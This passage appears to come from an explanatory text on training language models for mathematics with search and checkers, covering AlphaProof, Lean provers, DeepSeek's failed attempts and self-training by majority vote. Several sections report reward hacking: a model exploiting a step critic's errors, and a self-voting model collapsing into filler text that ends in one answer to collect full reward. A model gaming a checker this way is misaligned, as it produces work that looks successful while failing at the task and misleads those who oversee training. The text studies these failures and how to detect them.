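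They then translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, 302 from textbooks and 25 from the MATH dataset, added them to the training problems and tested the model on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. On its validation problems, success with one search rose from 28.5 to 33.6 percent, and success within 64 searches from 41.2 to 47.3 percent. Training on checked answers narrows the range of problems that many models can solve, but it didn't do so here. The varied problems may explain this, or the search may have found proofs that the model would rarely have written in one go. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because they compare retraining with more searching. They don't compare training on proofs found by search with training on proofs sampled in one go.

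### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind built a much larger version of this loop, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof combines a network of 3 billion parameters with a tree search close to AlphaGo Zero's. Two changes adapt the search to proofs:

- When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the proof needs all of them. The search therefore favors the one that looks hardest, since the others are useless if that one fails.
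- The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network proposes only a few at each state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the network proposes more.

Each tactic reduces the return by one point, and the return after a split depends only on the longest branch. Splitting a goal into subgoals that need 3 and 9 tactics gives a return of −9, while two subgoals of 6 tactics each give −6, although both splits need 12 tactics in total. This encourages the program to split problems evenly.

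To create training problems for AlphaProof, a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary mathematical language into about 80 million Lean statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated statement was useful practice, because a false statement can be disproved. A scheduling program gave priority to new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and allowed longer searches after failures.

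AlphaProof discarded failed attempts and trained its network to imitate the tactics in finished proofs and disproofs. AlphaGo Zero instead trained its network to match the share of search visits each move received at every position, whether the player went on to win or lose. AlphaProof's policy update is therefore closer to success conditioning, with a tree search generating the attempts.

Training took the equivalent of about 80,000 days on a single TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and the translations took another 100,000. The trained program solved about 30 percent of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far longer searches, so more search could not replace what the network had learned in training.

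More computation on each new problem still helped:

| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems, without geometry | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra training in the last two rows is expert iteration on a single problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof trains on them until it can prove the original. The variants range in difficulty, so AlphaProof can learn from the easier ones when the original is too hard to give any feedback. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems this way, after two to three days on each. A second program solved the geometry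 problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

Hubert and colleagues didn't train a version of AlphaProof that learned from plain sampling, either. The strongest evidence for search in AlphaProof is that longer searches solve more problems, but this is evidence about using search after training.

### Provers in 2026

By 2026, provers based on large language models had far surpassed small models with a tree search. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt AlphaProof's approach with open data and less than a ten-thousandth of its computation. Their program proved 50.8 percent of miniF2F's test problems within 16 attempts, while the best language-model prover they cite, Seed-Prover, had reached 99.6 percent. But large models benefit from enormous amounts of pretraining, and Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which approach would do better with equal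 computation.

Models are still being trained on proofs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model trained to work with Lean one lemma at a time, a step larger than a single tactic but smaller than a whole proof. By January 2026, the model had solved 581 of the 672 Putnam problems in PutnamBench, according to the table in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The leader at that time, Aleph Prover, had solved 668. *Numina Fuse* (2026) notes that several systems had reported solving all 672 by the end of September.

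In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a strong model still needs a search designed by people. In their system, the model edits a Lean file, receives the errors after every edit and can look up existing theorems. When the checker rejects a submitted proof, the model gets a summary of what has worked and failed, and continues from the same file. The loop ends when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. The model gets no instructions on how to divide up the problem or which branch to try next.

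With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, 78 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, and all six problems of the 2026 IMO. The first two results were records compared with work published up to August 27, 2026. h1 also settled eight problems that a public collection of conjectures listed as open. Some proofs took up to 95 hours of work and 1,123 summaries in a single attempt.

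Comparisons between systems that use the same language model are more informative about search. On five open problems posed by Paul Erdős, h1 succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts, at an average cost of $121 per success. AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the same model with parallel provers and AlphaProof, succeeded in 76 percent, at $317 per success. Only AlphaProof Nexus solved a sixth problem. On PutnamBench, h1 solved 598 problems with one attempt at each, while a system that plans a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents solved 597 with four attempts at each, at a higher cost.

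Frequent feedback from Lean mattered much more than a prescribed search. A simpler loop, in which the model rewrote the whole proof after each round of feedback, solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69 with the same model and budget. A capable model that is shown its errors can choose when to backtrack and try something else, so the model now does part of the search. But h1 doesn't train the model, so its results don't show whether proofs from a structured search would make better training data than proofs from a simple loop.

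### Tree search and critics for ordinary text

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's method to ordinary mathematical solutions. It prompted the model to mark each step of its reasoning and used a tree search guided by a critic to look for correct answers. It then trained both the model and the critic on the results and repeated the process. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among its unsuccessful attempts and gives reasons, but no scores. The search could improve answers when it used a critic trained beforehand, but repeated rounds of search and training didn't keep improving the model.

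One reason is the number of possible continuations. With at most 361 choices for each move, there are at most about $10^{512}$ games of Go that last 200 moves, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{28{,}700}$ texts of 6,100 tokens. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that a good model ignores, but many sensible continuations remain. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. If none of the permitted continuations contains the right idea, more simulations won't find it. AlphaProof reduces this problem by proposing more tactics at states that its search visits often.

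The other reason is that ordinary solutions don't give the critic a clear training signal, because the model may still revise what it has written. In Go, every finished game shows who won from each position, and in Lean, a finished proof shows how many tactics were left at each stage. Search that relies on the critic can't improve from round to round unless the critic does.

| | Go | Lean | Ordinary solution |
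|---|---|---|---|
| One step | a move | a tactic | no fixed unit |
| Is the step valid? | the rules decide | Lean decides | a person or a learned critic has to judge |
| What the critic learns to predict | the winner | tactics still needed | chance of a correct answer |

DeepSeek also tried a critic without a tree search. This critic, a *process reward model*, scored each step of a solution. It was useful for choosing among finished answers, but its benefits during training didn't justify the extra computation. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and even harder to judge as correct or incorrect. People are too slow to label enough steps, and DeepSeek found that labels from models may not be good enough. A policy trained against such a critic also learned to exploit its mistakes, a problem called *reward hacking*.

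DeepSeek cautions that these failures don't show that either method is unworkable. A 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, cited in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), had a better result with a step-level critic. Sun and colleagues trained the critic on problems from the three easiest levels of the MATH benchmark, and training with it enabled models to solve problems from the two hardest levels. The two findings are compatible because a critic can be accurate enough for limited training on school and competition mathematics, where the steps are fairly clear, but still fail under the much longer training that R1 received.

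Lean can also recheck a proof after an edit, which makes it more useful as a source of training data. Kripner and Straka's program removed tactics one at a time and kept the shorter proof whenever Lean still accepted it. In one run this shortened 59 percent of the proofs that had more than one tactic. A model trained to imitate the original proofs would have copied the unnecessary steps. If a program deletes a paragraph from an ordinary written solution, the final answer stays the same whether or not the remaining argument supports it.

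### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that compares only the final answer accepts any solution that reaches the right one, even if the reasoning is flawed. For example, a model may make two errors that cancel, or find a pattern in small cases and assume that it continues. Fine-tuning on such a solution raises the probability of every step in it.

Guessing alone can produce many of these false successes. Suppose a model can work out a fifth of the questions on a test with four options each and guesses on the rest. It gets 40 percent right, and half of the solutions that pass the filter are guesses. Questions with a numerical answer are safer, but the share of bad solutions among those accepted still rises as problems get harder. If bad reasoning reaches the right number 1 percent of the time, about 1 percent of the accepted solutions are bad on a problem that the model solves properly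 half the time, compared with 91 percent on a problem that it solves properly once in a thousand attempts. Limiting the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does to keep easy problems from dominating, gives hard problems more weight and so raises the overall share of bad solutions.

Yue and colleagues read a model's solutions to problems that it rarely solves. Of the problems for which the model reached a correct answer, 4 percent had no valid solution before reinforcement learning and 8 percent had none afterward. The share of invalid solutions could be much higher, because a problem counted as properly solved if it had just one valid solution.

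A correctly working proof assistant rejects invalid reasoning, but it can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Before the 2024 IMO, Lean experts judged AlphaProof's translation system on 50 representative IMO problems, and it got 60 percent right on the first try. A proof of a mistranslated statement can be valid without solving the original problem. Mistranslations did little harm to AlphaProof's training, because the network was learning to prove whatever statement it received. They matter much more when the goal is to solve the original problem, so experts translated the competition problems by hand.

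Human translations contain errors too. Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem proved in the early 2000s, because that version, from a public collection, was missing a condition. The software around a proof assistant can also fail. Kripner and Straka found that the interface they used to run Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and rechecked it separately. AlphaProof also rechecked each finished proof and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

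### Letting the model vote on the answer

Answer keys and formal statements take work to produce. Shafayat and colleagues replaced them with a vote. For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Solutions that agree with it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A policy-gradient method then updates the model, and the next vote uses the updated model's answers.

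A majority vote among a model's answers can be a good checker at first, because correct solutions tend to agree while mistakes lead to many different answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 77.9 percent on the AIME with single answers and 86.7 percent with a majority vote. But training on the vote can teach the model to give the majority's answer every time, even when it is wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems without the answer key, then tested it on three separate competitions. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. For two of the sets, this peak matched the best results of training with the answer key. For the third and most difficult set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, the peak was 75 percent of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually reached.

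After about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy began to fall, and then it collapsed. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original version. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the problem. This strategy earns the full reward under the voting rule, because if all 32 solutions end in the same number, they all agree with the majority. The same thing happened with the easier MATH problems after longer training.

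### Errors that more samples don't remove

Luck like that in the server-repair example averages out over many attempts. A checker's mistake stays the same however often the model is tested.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A majority vote among 3 solutions picks the right answer 35 percent of the time. With 31 solutions this falls to about 13 percent, and with 101 to about 2 percent, because a larger vote is more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

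Selection can also turn a rare flaw into a common one. Suppose an honest method gets the right answer half the time, and a trick always passes the checker but never gives a right answer. The model first uses the trick 1 percent of the time. Each round of imitating the accepted attempts doubles the odds of the trick, because the checker accepts it twice as often as the honest method. After seven rounds, the model uses the trick 56 percent of the time. The acceptance rate has risen from 50.5 to 78 percent, while the true success rate has fallen from 49.5 to 22 percent. A small batch of attempts in the first round might not include the trick, but a large one almost certainly would.

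Someone watching only the acceptance rate would think training was going well, so detecting the problem requires information that doesn't come from the checker. Shafayat and colleagues found that having the correct answers to 1 percent of the DAPO problems was enough to show when to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on every test.

Another experiment kept the checker fixed. The original model's majority answer to each problem was computed once and served as the answer key throughout training. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as when the majority vote was retaken each round. Some of the stored answers were wrong, but the model could no longer earn a higher reward by changing the majority answer.

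Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data, and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with the answer key. The method worked even when the easy problems were chosen by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which requires no correct answers. The majority answer is more often right on easy problems, and learning to solve them may be easier than learning to give the same answer to everything.

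DeepSeek limited its use of learned judges for similar reasons. It graded R1's answers to reasoning tasks with rules and answer keys. General tasks such as writing have no answer key, so DeepSeek had to use a reward model trained on preferences. It added that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking.
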